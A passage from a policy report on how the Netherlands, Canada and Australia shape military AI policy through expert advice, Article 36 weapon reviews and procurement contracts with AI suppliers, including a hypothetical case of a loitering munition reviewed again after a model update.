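| 5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for rules | Accepted, including the advisers' criteria, but with no fixed definition |
| 6. Develop semi-autonomous weapons with allies; control exports and screen investments | Largely accepted, with a warning against depending completely on any one power, even an ally |
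| 7. Press NATO for common standards and compatible systems | The Netherlands would argue for these "even more strongly" |
| 8. Make explainable AI the basis of policy | Accepted; Defence was already writing design guidelines, which software bought from companies must also meet |
| 9. Make agreements with companies and scientists on development and procurement | Accepted, mostly by reference to the answers on 6 and 8 |
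| 10. Update the advice in good time | Accepted, "at a future milestone" |

Much of this is agreement rather than influence, because on research, allied cooperation and explainable AI the ministers mostly described work that their departments were already doing. They refused the parts that would have constrained them, rejecting compulsory publication on grounds of state security and commercial confidentiality. The advisers had also raised strict state responsibility, under which a state would answer for the damage a weapon causes even if it had taken every precaution. The ministers replied that current law contains no such rule for these weapons, but they promised to explore the idea, and the Netherlands was helping to fund a SIPRI study of responsibility.

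The government's support for a ban is the best evidence that the advice changed something. On 10 December 2021, two days after the report arrived, the defence minister, Henk Kamp, told an MP that the government rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance. His answer, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2021), still relied on the 2016 reply to the advisers. Six months later the government also wanted an international ban. The Dutch armed forces had not planned to buy such weapons, so the change was in diplomacy, and that same year the Netherlands backed the two-tier proposal at the UN. But the ministers' "in full" was an overstatement, because they defined the banned weapons by lawfulness, while the advisers had defined them by the absence of human control.

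Politics may explain part of the change. A new cabinet took office in January 2022, and its defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, belonged to D66, as Belhaj did. Parliament was also pressing the government. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate on Belhaj's paper, an MP asked what the new report meant for the minister's view of a ban. Still, the ministers answered the advisers point by point and called their letter the new basis for Dutch policy. Without the report, they could have changed their minds more slowly or without announcing it.

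The duty to reply also kept parliament discussing the subject. Two committees questioned both ministers about the letter on 5 October 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). MPs later asked what the government had done since to bring a ban closer, and it cited the REAIM summit, among other things, as the Tweede Kamer recorded. The advice was limited, however, because AIV and CAVV had written mainly about weapons. In a later letter, the Dutch government treated its reply as its position on autonomous weapons, but noted that military AI matters just as much for data analysis, decision support and surveillance.

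### Research institutes behind the advice

The advisers consulted specialists from two institutes for their report. Three were from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, which does a good deal of work for the defence ministry. One of them, Pieter Elands, co-wrote a 2019 article on governing the behaviour of intelligent systems, which the advisers cited. They also consulted Berenice Boutin of the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, who leads a research project on building law and ethics into military AI. In their reply, the ministers did not credit either institute with a particular decision. On explainable AI, however, they mentioned research with "knowledge institutions" on how people and machines work together and on how to verify autonomous systems, which is the kind of work TNO does.

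The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, can fairly claim that the Dutch defence ministry heard its argument, but not that it changed the policy. In January 2021, HCSS's *The Ethics of Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* offered the ministry recommendations and raised the idea of a "system of control" that involves everyone concerned throughout a system's life. The ministers took much the same view in their 2022 letter, but Australia had presented its own system of control in 2019, and AIV and CAVV made a similar recommendation in 2021.

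The footnotes of the 2022 letter are stronger evidence. In them, the ministers listed research on human control that the government had paid for, including a June 2021 SIPRI report and Merel Ekelhof's 2019 doctoral thesis in Amsterdam. The advisers also consulted Ekelhof.

### Canada's open letters and the 2019 instruction

Canadian ministers are not obliged to answer outside experts, several of whom have sought a response publicly. Clearpath Robotics, of Waterloo, Ontario, declared its support in 2014 for a ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and promised not to build them. According to Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, it was the first company in the world to back such a ban. The declaration carried some weight because Clearpath also sold robots to military customers. In August 2017 its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was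 the first to sign an open letter in which 116 founders of robotics and AI companies warned the UN about autonomous weapons.

In November 2017, more than 200 Canadian AI researchers wrote to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, asking Canada to support and take a lead on an international ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control. The legal scholar Ian Kerr led the effort, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the best-known AI researchers. They timed the letter to come shortly before the first meeting of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons.

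Two years later they seemed to have succeeded. In December 2019 Trudeau sent his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, a mandate letter, the public list of tasks that a Canadian prime minister gives each minister. It included advancing international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, which was close to what the researchers had asked for. But Trudeau did not say where the task came from, and campaign groups had been asking for a ban for years. It is reasonable to think the campaign helped put it there, but the only evidence is the order of events.

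Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, which is also based in Waterloo, had followed the subject for eight years when she gave her account in early 2023. She said the government never implemented the mandate. Canada was largely silent at the UN talks, very rarely making statements or asking the experts questions, and never published a formal position on autonomous weapons. Nobody outside government could tell whether the instruction still applied to Mélanie Joly, who was foreign minister by then.

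Marijan gives several reasons why Canada did not campaign for a ban. Most of its allies preferred voluntary measures such as codes of conduct, so a campaign would have set Canada apart from them. Officials at the foreign and defence ministries had no clear political direction. Project Ploughshares mainly blamed a lack of political will and serious funding, since Canada had academics, human rights researchers and a willing industry. Marijan saw Canada's silence as a likely sign that it no longer wanted to lead work on binding rules.

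The instruction the researchers had won was probably easier to drop because Trudeau gave it in a mandate letter. The letter set a task, but no procedure obliged anyone to act on it, and Canadian law did not require Champagne to tell parliament what had become of it. Champagne held the post for just over a year, and by the end of October 2021 Canada had its third foreign minister since the instruction. The defence department, which plans and operates with the United States, also had its own interests to protect. In 2022 Canada signed on to the list of voluntary good practices. It could still say that it favoured a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, because nobody had defined the term.

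The Canadian defence department pays for outside advice through a programme called Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS). It offers grants, scholarships and expert briefings, and supports research networks. One product was a policy brief by Okello and Niazi (2023), *Running Out of Time for the Desecuritization of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It recommended that Canada consult a forum of experts from across the country before settling its position on a treaty, send its own experts to the GGE, and help Canadian campaign groups take part. Such a forum would bring Canada closer to the Dutch arrangement, though ministers could still ignore its advice.

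### Australia's in-house experts

Australian researchers sent their own letter on the same day as the Canadians. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, organised it, and more than a hundred colleagues signed. They asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to take much the same stand against weapons without meaningful human control. The letter may have informed public debate, but it did not change Australia's diplomatic position, since Australia still opposed any work towards a treaty a year later.

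The government also paid for expertise closer to the armed forces. In 2017 it announced a research centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems in Brisbane, with A$50 million from Defence over seven years. The centre brought companies and universities together to develop autonomous systems and funded research on their ethics and law. Lauren Sanders, whose criticism of Australia's system of control appears above, worked in a University of Queensland research group that received some of this money.

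Defence scientists, the air force and the centre held a workshop on ethical AI in Canberra in the middle of 2019. About a hundred people took part, from the armed forces, other government bodies, industry and universities. The main result was *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the Defence Science and Technology Group, the department's research arm, published in 2021. Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia, who wrote it, sorted the participants' concerns under five headings, each with a question:

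- responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
- governance: how do people control it?
- trust: how can people trust it?
- law: how can the forces use it lawfully?
- traceability: how does anyone record what it did?

The report also contains three tools for projects of increasing risk. A project team first completes a checklist describing the military setting, the decisions the AI will support and the people involved. The team then fills in a risk matrix, listing each ethical or legal problem with its likelihood, its consequences, the planned remedy and the person responsible for carrying it out. For the riskiest projects, the contractor writes a legal and ethical assurance plan explaining how the product will meet the department's requirements. Defence scientists then tried the method on a hypothetical command-and-control system.

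This is more practical than anything the Canadian researchers or the Dutch advisers produced, since a project manager could fill in the matrix in an afternoon. But the method was never official policy. Defence published it as a workshop report and did not require anyone to use it. Devitt, who helped write the method, later gave it a prominent place in an account of how Australia governs AI in defence, written with the lawyer Damian Copeland.

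The 2026 policy shares several of the method's concerns, above all responsibility and traceability. However, the department adapted its principles from civilian government texts, and similar lists were common by then. The method may well have prepared officials for the 2026 rules, but the published texts do not show that it did, and the policy came a full five years later.

The Australian arrangement also limited what experts could discuss. All five of the method's questions are about how Defence can use AI properly, on the assumption that it will use it. Walsh and the other signatories had asked whether Australia should rule out some weapons altogether, and they had to write to the prime minister to do so.

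### Whether defence money compromises the advice

Many of these experts took money from a defence ministry or worked for one, so critics can fairly ask how independent they were. In the Netherlands, a retired lieutenant general, Jan Broeks, chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 advice. Of the 21 experts it consulted, seven worked for the two ministries that would have to respond to the advice, including three unnamed specialists from military intelligence. Only one, Daan Kayser of PAX, came from a campaign group. The CAVV's own evaluation gives a foreign ministry mailbox as its contact address and thanks the ministry's interns for their help. In Australia, defence researchers helped write the ethics method.

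The best evidence that funded experts can be independent is that some have reached conclusions their funders did not want. In 2021, AIV and CAVV recommended a ban that the Dutch government had until then avoided. In the 2021 report on allied AI principles, which MINDS funded, Marijan questioned whether the American-led AI Partnership for Defense, which Canada had joined, could set good rules by talking only to allies. Okello and Niazi, also funded by MINDS, went further. They held the United States, Russia, India and Israel chiefly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations in 2021, and urged Canada to agree a timetable for new ones with like-minded governments.

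Their brief also recommends that Canada support domestic standards, weapon reviews and close work between designers and lawyers, instead of trying to halt or prohibit autonomous weapons. A defence ministry would like this advice much better than their other recommendation. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, but they do not read as if the department had dictated them.

Money and access seem to influence which questions experts are asked more than how they answer. A ministry that pays for a workshop on using AI ethically will get advice on that subject, however honest the participants are. The Dutch advisers have some protection because they may take up a subject without being asked, but ministers requested both of their reports on autonomous weapons and wrote the questions. Even so, in 2015 the ministers asked directly about a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, which participants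 in the Australian workshop were not asked about.

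## Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states parties to review the legality of new weapons. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty covers acquisition, it applies equally to imported and domestically made weapons. The review must consider the circumstances of use because few weapons are unlawful everywhere, but many would be unlawful in a crowded street.

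### Why a buyer cannot borrow the seller's review

Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have all ratified the Protocol. The United States, their main ally and supplier, signed but never ratified it. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that American lawyers do review weapons, but Washington treats this as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty. An American statement in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, an online guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber centre CCDCOE, says that lawyers first check whether the law of war would prohibit a new weapon outright, and later review the particular operations that use it.

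An ally can ask to see the conclusion of an American legal review but cannot adopt it. In its guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a purchasing state must do its own review, whatever the vendor or another government has concluded. One reason is that vendors exaggerate. Another is that the buyer may use the weapon with equipment or tactics that the seller never considered. The law also differs from country to country. All three middle powers have joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and the United States has joined neither, so an American lawyer could correctly approve a shell that a Canadian lawyer must reject.

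### From request to decision

The Dutch procedure is the best documented of the three. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes it using the authorities' answers to a questionnaire. A review starts when one of the armed services wants a new weapon or type of ammunition and sends a request to the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. The Netherlands set up this commission in 1978, nine years before it ratified the Protocol. Under the *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (Staatscourant, 2014), the commission can also advise on its own initiative, and it considers developing law as well as law in force.

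A working group of lawyers, doctors, procurement staff and officers from each service then investigates. It starts with the manufacturer's specifications, and how far it trusts them depends on the weapon and on past dealings with the firm. If it needs more information, it can ask the service or the manufacturer to run tests, or turn to TNO, the research organisation that advised on the 2021 report. The group never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. It may give weight to a foreign government's assessment if that government explains its reasoning or has a good record in such reviews.

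The Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik's *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022) is a published opinion on an imported American kit that adds laser guidance to the unguided rockets of Apache helicopters. The opinion lists two references: a data sheet from the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a 2017 US Army memorandum clearing the rocket for use on the Apache. These may be enough to review a rocket that follows a laser beam onto a target, but a reviewer would learn far less from a data sheet about software that chooses the target.

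The legal questions follow a common pattern, which Colonel Damian Copeland, a senior Australian military lawyer, sets out in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024):

1. Is the item a weapon, means or method of warfare under the country's own definition?
2. Does a specific rule prohibit or restrict it, as with blinding lasers?
3. Would it break a general rule, by causing unnecessary suffering or by striking indiscriminately?
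4. Does national policy add further limits?

In the Netherlands the working group's draft goes to the commission, which the chief of defence chairs, and then to the minister, whose decision binds the armed forces. The minister can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. By 2017 very few weapons had passed without conditions. The forces put these conditions into operating instructions or directives. Officials warn a service early if its request is likely to fail, so that it can withdraw or propose something else. The published opinions therefore probably understate how often the lawyers object. The commission can reopen an opinion, and in 2015 it extensively changed one. It can also require a new review after a set period.

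Australia described its procedure in *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, a working paper for the UN's CCW Group of Governmental Experts in August 2018. The trigger for review is broader than in the Netherlands. An internal Department of Defence instruction, released under freedom of information law, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point in a weapon project. The lawyers must review a new or "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. The defence force revised its guide for reviewers in 2024, and Buchan reports that reviewers may find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations".

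Canada has disclosed much less. In a 2022 statement, which CCDCOE also reproduces, it acknowledged that parties to the Protocol must review new weapons and applied the duty to cyber capabilities. The voluntary practices it backed at the UN that year also covered legal reviews. The Office of the Judge Advocate General advises the forces on military law, so its lawyers presumably conduct or supervise the reviews. But these statements do not specify what triggers a Canadian review, what evidence the lawyers require or who can overrule them.

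### What AI changes for the reviewer

In a traditional review, reviewers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and leave the targeting rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander who uses it. Because an autonomous weapon's software does part of the targeting, Copeland proposes a "functional review", in which lawyers and engineers decide what standard of compliance each targeting function must meet and test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. They also decide how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it. A weapon may pass in one scenario and fail in another. The revised Australian guide includes this step, and in March 2024 the defence force planned to trial it over the next 12 to 24 months.

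Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground in the rain. The reviewer could turn those test results into a checklist for commanders.

Functional review would also require a change in Dutch practice. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Dutch commission doesn't usually assess reliability, because buyers already check it to protect the troops. That makes sense for a rifle, which mostly endangers its user when it jams, but an unreliable recognition model endangers the drivers of vehicles it misidentifies.

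Even when a neural network tests well, a reviewer cannot be sure that it will do as well in a new place, because developers often cannot explain why it reached a result. Enemies can also disguise objects to fool it. Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* reports that Hagström, a speaker at a UN side event, said perfect predictability was impossible for autonomous weapons and instead stressed extensive testing and well-trained operators.

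Governments have less information for legal reviews when they buy weapons from abroad. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that legal review should be part of the whole design process, and suggest that governments take part by funding research. Australia can review a drone during design if it is designed in Brisbane, but when it orders a finished American or Israeli weapon, the firm has already chosen the training data.

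A voluntary American declaration on military AI, endorsed by dozens of states, provides for data sources and design methods that defence personnel can audit. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West 2024), a Canadian paper with defence department funding, quotes the wording as "their relevant defense personnel". Read narrowly, that phrase covers the developing state's own staff but not a customer state's.

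The buyer can still refuse to take performance on trust. Buchan would make technical experts responsible for satisfying reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If no restriction is adequate, the forces cannot deploy it. This gives the buyer some leverage, because if a supplier withholds test results, the buyer may be able to use the product only in limited settings, such as at sea.

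### A loitering munition after an update

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch unit has bought a foreign loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. In the manufacturer's tests, the recognition model finds 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a target. The reviewers approve the weapon for use against armoured vehicles in open country and limit each search to twenty minutes.

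A year later the manufacturer sends an update and says the model now finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles. It doesn't mention that the new model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500, mostly farm machinery, for an armoured one. If each flight passes twenty civilian vehicles, the weapon now makes this mistake once every 25 flights instead of once every 100, so the danger to farmers has quadrupled even though the advertised figure has improved.

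Under Australia's instruction, the lawyers would have to decide whether a model update was a material modification. In the Netherlands, a review normally starts when a service requests a new weapon or type of ammunition, so a software update that arrives as routine maintenance might not prompt one. The Dutch commission could close that gap by approving weapons only on condition that it is notified of every model change. Canada's public statements leave open whether an update would require a review.

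A sensible rule would tie the response to the kind of change:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The munition may attack a new type of target, such as lorries | New legal review before use |
| The manufacturer changes the recognition model or its confidence threshold | Repeat the original tests; new review if mistakes about civilian objects increase |
| The unit moves to a town, or to snow that the tests did not cover | New tests and a new review |
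| The munition may search for longer, over a wider area or without a data link | New review |
| Crews report mistaken attacks or near misses | Stop using it until a new review is complete |
| The manufacturer fits a better battery, with no effect on search time or area | Record the change |

In the example, the repeated tests would reveal the farm machinery problem and trigger a new review. The reviewers could then keep the old version in service, or accept the new one only where there is no farm traffic. Both options require the test data and a supplier willing to support the older version, so the buyer has to secure these in the contract.

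### Proposals for systems that keep changing

Lawyers broadly agree that a changed weapon may need another review, but they disagree about how often. The ICRC regards the duty as continuing, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, so a modification that affects a weapon's use triggers a new review. Australia's guide calls for autonomous weapons to be reviewed throughout their life. Copeland divides this process into an early stage that informs the designers, a decision on legality before use, and monitoring once the weapon is in service. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a "material change", which would include turning defensive cyber software into a tool that attacks enemy networks but not making a drone lighter to save fuel.

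Buchan's rule is practical because governments carry out few reviews. Sweden's review body was handling two or three a year in 2017, and monthly updates to a single drone would overwhelm it if each required a full review. But nobody can tell from a supplier's description whether a retrained model has materially changed, so someone has to test it, which is much of what Australia means by monitoring. Testing every new version routinely, and carrying out a full review when the results get worse, would largely satisfy both positions.

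A system that keeps learning in the field is harder to review because the version that reviewers tested no longer exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes a register that ties each approval to an identified state of the system. The register would record whether the model is fixed, and checks would compare the fielded system with the registered one. An unauthorised learning update would be a ground for withdrawing the approval. The proposal depends on suppliers giving the register accurate information, but quietly changing the model would at least breach the approval. The UN offers no comparable help. Drafters there removed re-review from the text before the experts finished a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called "significantly watered down".

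For decision-support systems, the first question is whether Article 36 covers them at all. Buchan argues that it covers those used in targeting, as "means" of warfare, because they directly affect a force's ability to attack even when people make the final decision. The examples are three Israeli systems: Lavender, which marks suspected fighters; Where's Daddy?, which tracks them to their homes; and Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike. Article 36 would not cover software for mapping terrain or navigating. By this reasoning, each NATO member that has joined the Protocol and uses the alliance's Maven system for targeting needs to review it.

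Existing review procedures don't fit targeting software well. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, so an ally that buys American targeting software may find no American weapon review to consult. The Dutch commission reviews instruments "intended to cause harm or damage". In a 2017 paper with Switzerland, the Netherlands accepted that the review of a missile system should include a targeting sensor installed as part of it. A separate program that sends suggestions to an officer's screen is less clearly covered. If reviewers did examine such a program, they would have to study how long officers spend on each suggestion as well as how often the software is right.

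### Whether national reviews are enough

National reviews appeal to countries that buy their weapons because a government can start them immediately, without consensus in Geneva, and can impose conditions on a foreign product without its manufacturer's agreement. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) presents Britain's reviews as an assurance to soldiers, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. Critics doubt that reviews can provide so much assurance.

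Critics complain that few governments carry out these reviews. The ICRC knows of 15 to 20 that do, out of the 174 states that have ratified the Protocol. Supporters answer that governments can teach each other. Britain has described a forum on reviews that brought together 14 states, and Australia has convened a series of expert meetings on autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers the third, held in Geneva in March 2025. But the governments that attend are probably those that already take reviews seriously, and the meetings cannot oblige others to start.

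Critics also object to secrecy. The UN rapporteur Christof Heyns asked for transparent reviews of robotic weapons in 2013, as Blanchard and Goussac recall, but most governments still keep their reviews confidential. The Netherlands is an exception. In another article in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), the commission's secretary, Hans Boddens Hosang, recounts that the commission went through its old opinions in 2019 and 2020 and advised the minister to release almost all of them, with some passages blacked out. The ministry has published opinions since then, although in 2022 ministers refused to make full publication compulsory. Boddens Hosang thinks the benefits of publication far outweigh the concerns.

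The Dutch example shows that secrecy is avoidable, but publication may reveal least about the weapons most relevant to this report. The exceptions to publication include commercial secrets and information under American export restrictions, and the test results of an imported targeting model could easily fall into both categories.

Differing standards are the hardest problem. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) warned that, with no agreed standards or outside oversight, governments could review the same weapon and reach different conclusions. Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic suggested ways to strengthen reviews, including independent enforcement bodies and automatic re-review when new evidence of harm appears. Some differences may be legitimate because governments have accepted different treaties and fight in different places, but that doesn't justify two governments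 with the same obligations tolerating different error rates. The Dutch and Australian policies on human control give no figure for how often a weapon may mistake a tractor for a tank, so each reviewer has to choose one.

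## Buying military AI and setting terms for suppliers

Lawyers reviewing a weapon can see the supplier's test results, or insist on an older version of a model, only if the contract gives them those rights. Purchasing therefore looks like a promising tool for a country that cannot build the most advanced AI itself, because a firm that wants the order has to meet the government's conditions. The government's leverage is strongest before it signs. Afterwards, the forces train on the system and organise their work around it, so leaving gets more expensive every year. Suppliers also answer to their own governments, which a customer's contract cannot bind. Allies of the United States saw this in June 2026, when Washington forced Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to withdraw two of them almost overnight.

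### How a buyer's position changes during a purchase

A purchase usually runs through six stages, and the buyer's position weakens as it goes on.

| Stage | What happens | What the buyer can still insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The ministry writes down what the system must do, where and within what limits | Anything, because it can still decide not to buy |
| Tender | Firms make offers | Test data and audit rights as a condition of bidding, if more than one firm can do the job |
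| Contract | Both sides agree price and terms | Whatever the chosen firm will concede to get the order |
| Acceptance | The forces test the delivered system and pay | Repairs or a refund, if the contract sets a pass mark |
| Support | The supplier sends updates and fixes faults | Only what the contract already provides |
| Exit | The ministry replaces or abandons the system | Return of its data and time to switch, if the contract provides for them |

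Dutch ministers used the requirement stage when they extended Defence's planned guidelines on explainable AI to software from companies. That stage is also parliament's best chance to influence a purchase. If the ministry had not yet ordered the American uncrewed combat aircraft that an MP asked about in March 2026, parliament could still influence the specification. MPs who learn of a purchase only after the contract is signed can mostly just ask why it went wrong.

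A firm bidding for a military AI contract risks losing the order to a competitor if it refuses to share its test data. When no other firm can meet the requirement, the ministry has to accept the refusal or go without.

Acceptance is the last stage at which the buyer still holds some of the money, so the contract needs a numerical standard for the software's performance. For example, it could require the software to mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a target, on images that the buyer chooses. The ministry would then have grounds to withhold payment if the software failed, whereas the two sides could dispute the meaning of a clause that only required it to recognise civilian vehicles "reliably". The legal reviewers need the same figure, so it makes sense for them to help write the clause.

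Once the system is in service, the customer's size strongly affects whether a supplier will keep an old version of a model running and secure. For example, if that work costs the supplier €2 million a year and the customer pays €5 million a year, it would take 40 per cent of the revenue, and the supplier will probably refuse or charge extra. If five countries want the same old version and pay €25 million a year between them, it would take 8 per cent. A single middle power is usually in the position of the €5 million customer.

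### What to put in the contract

In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) proposes that suppliers disclose a model's architecture and the sources of its training data, because a buyer may know the brand names on a contract without knowing what the designers built the system to prioritise or refuse. A year earlier, in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, Gupta proposed narrower terms for Canada, under which vendors would give independent reviewers event logs, a record of model versions and a thorough explanation whenever something went wrong. The forces would not deploy a system whose supplier could not do this.

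The narrower version is probably easier to get. Architecture and training data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a small order gives it little reason to reveal them. Event logs reveal much less about the product, but a contract should still require them to record what the software detected, what it recommended and which version was running. Without the version number, investigators cannot tell whether a mistake came from the model that testers approved or from a later one.

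One problem with supplier control over updates is that customers may be unable to make changes they want. Gupta gives the example of the French Rafale fighter. France kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial modification, including fitting its own weapons. F-35 owners depend on the United States in much the same way.

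At other times the supplier makes a change that the customer does not want or does not notice. Gupta calls the worst version of this a "soft kill switch". Under pressure from its government, a provider could slow its responses, let accuracy slip or switch to an older model, and then deny it. Gupta gives no case of a supplier doing this to an ally. A customer can guard against it fairly cheaply by running the same few thousand test images through the system every month and comparing the scores, provided the contract permits such tests. Gupta would also require suppliers to report any material change in a model's capability or accuracy, and would bar them from withdrawing a service during an active conflict.

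Data location is the contract term buyers are most likely to overrate. A ministry can require a cloud company to keep military data in Ottawa or Canberra, which protects it against some risks. But the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Gupta cites a 2025 Canadian white paper's conclusion that physical location no longer guarantees control. Location still matters in wartime because data centres can be attacked. During the conflict between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from many countries.

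Both buyers and suppliers can limit how military AI is used. Anthropic's contracts barred American agencies from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, when the company refused to loosen these terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI took over the work within hours, according to Gupta. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive in June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

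No middle power can push a supplier that hard, and some might not want to. The limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic defended resembles the principle on lethal force in Canada's 2024 AI strategy, although Ottawa has not made that principle binding. The dispute should worry Ottawa because a company whose largest customer objects to such limits has an incentive to drop them from its products. A ministry that wants them will have to specify them itself, and pay for a separate version if the standard one no longer has them.

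### Developing a weapon with a foreign firm

Australia's Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that can gather intelligence and attack targets. The navy and the government's defence scientists developed it with Anduril, an American defence company that also helped fund it. Anduril (2025) says the development contract was worth A$140 million over three years and that it delivered all three prototypes on time and on budget. On 10 September 2025, ministers announced A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Sharks under a contract with Anduril's Australian arm (Australian Department of Defence, *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles*, 2025).

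This sequence gave Australia a better position than most customers have. For about three years it could stop after spending a fairly small amount, while Anduril was hoping for a follow-on order that turned out to be twelve times as large. Government scientists helped with the design, and lawyers could in principle have joined them, as Sanders and Copeland recommend.

Australia's position is weaker now that it has committed the larger sum. The five-year contract covers delivery, maintenance and further development, so the navy depends on one company for all three. The government describes the vessel as designed and built in Australia, while the defence publisher Janes reports that it is based on Anduril's own Dive-XL. Both can be true if Australian engineers did the adaptation, but Anduril's part in the design affects who can alter the software later. If the company holds the rights to the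 core code, the navy will need its help with every substantial change, even though the factory is in Sydney. Anduril also sees considerable potential for exports, which would spread the cost of support across more customers but make Australia a smaller part of the business.

Parliament and outside researchers cannot judge whether Australia got a good price because the size of the fleet is secret, though the navy may have good reasons for hiding it. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the announcement gave no number of vessels and that the defence minister, Richard Marles, spoke only of "dozens". Each vessel would cost about A$70 million if there were two dozen and about A$35 million if there were four dozen, including several years of support.

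Speed also affects a government's bargaining with suppliers. At the opening of Anduril's Sydney factory in October 2025, the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, praised a procurement process that had gone from concept to reality in under three years (Australian Department of Defence, *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*, 2025). Australia could buy Ghost Shark quickly without conceding much because the prototypes came before the big order. Governments in a hurry may skip that step. A government that tells parliament its forces urgently need drones, as the Dutch ministry did in July 2026, also reveals that urgency to suppliers.

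### Buying jointly

Small customers can also combine their orders. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada, later open to allies in Europe and Asia. The partners would buy together, agree standards and accept one another's certification. The writers expect lower prices, more bargaining power and a market large enough to keep good founders from leaving for San Francisco.

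Their most useful idea for a buyer is shared testing. The two countries would set up joint ranges to test AI systems under realistic military conditions and use the results in purchasing decisions. A ministry that buys a few dozen munitions can hardly afford a test programme covering snow, dust, jamming and crowded roads. If several ministries share the cost, each gets evidence that does not come from the manufacturer, which is the kind reviewers most often lack.

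Joint buying has drawbacks that the proposal mentions only briefly. One is that the partners have to agree on a single set of terms. If Canada insists that a person approve every attack and its partner does not, the supplier can deliver two versions, which loses part of the saving, or the two governments can settle on the weaker rule. McDonald and colleagues concede that full compatibility may be out of reach in some military fields and want room for national differences. Another drawback is that each member of a large group has little influence. NATO, which uses Palantir's Maven system, is a bigger customer than any one European army, but Canada and the Netherlands are only two of its 32 members, and a condition that only one of them wants is unlikely to end up in the contract.

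Canada was the first country outside the EU to join Security Action for Europe (SAFE), through which the EU lends up to €150 billion for defence purchases. Canadian firms can now bid for the contracts, which helps Canadian industry and might one day widen the choice of non-American suppliers. Joining does not by itself give the Canadian forces better terms from their current suppliers.

### Backing a domestic AI company

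In the summer of 2025 the Canadian government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to find out where Canadian-built systems could improve public services. The memorandum concerned the civil service and was not a purchase order. In Policy Options, Gupta argued that the government should use the momentum to issue a public directive on military AI, with testing requirements and controls on when a system may engage a target.

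A firm like Cohere appeals to Canada's defence ministry because it is subject to Canadian law, and a foreign commerce department cannot simply order it to cut off the Canadian army. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, reads Canada's AI strategy as an implicit admission that foreign governments could cut off access to AI, because it supports both Cohere and open models, which anyone can download and no single government controls. Geist thinks this support is not enough, because Canada will not outspend or outbuild the American companies and many organisations cannot rely on open models alone.

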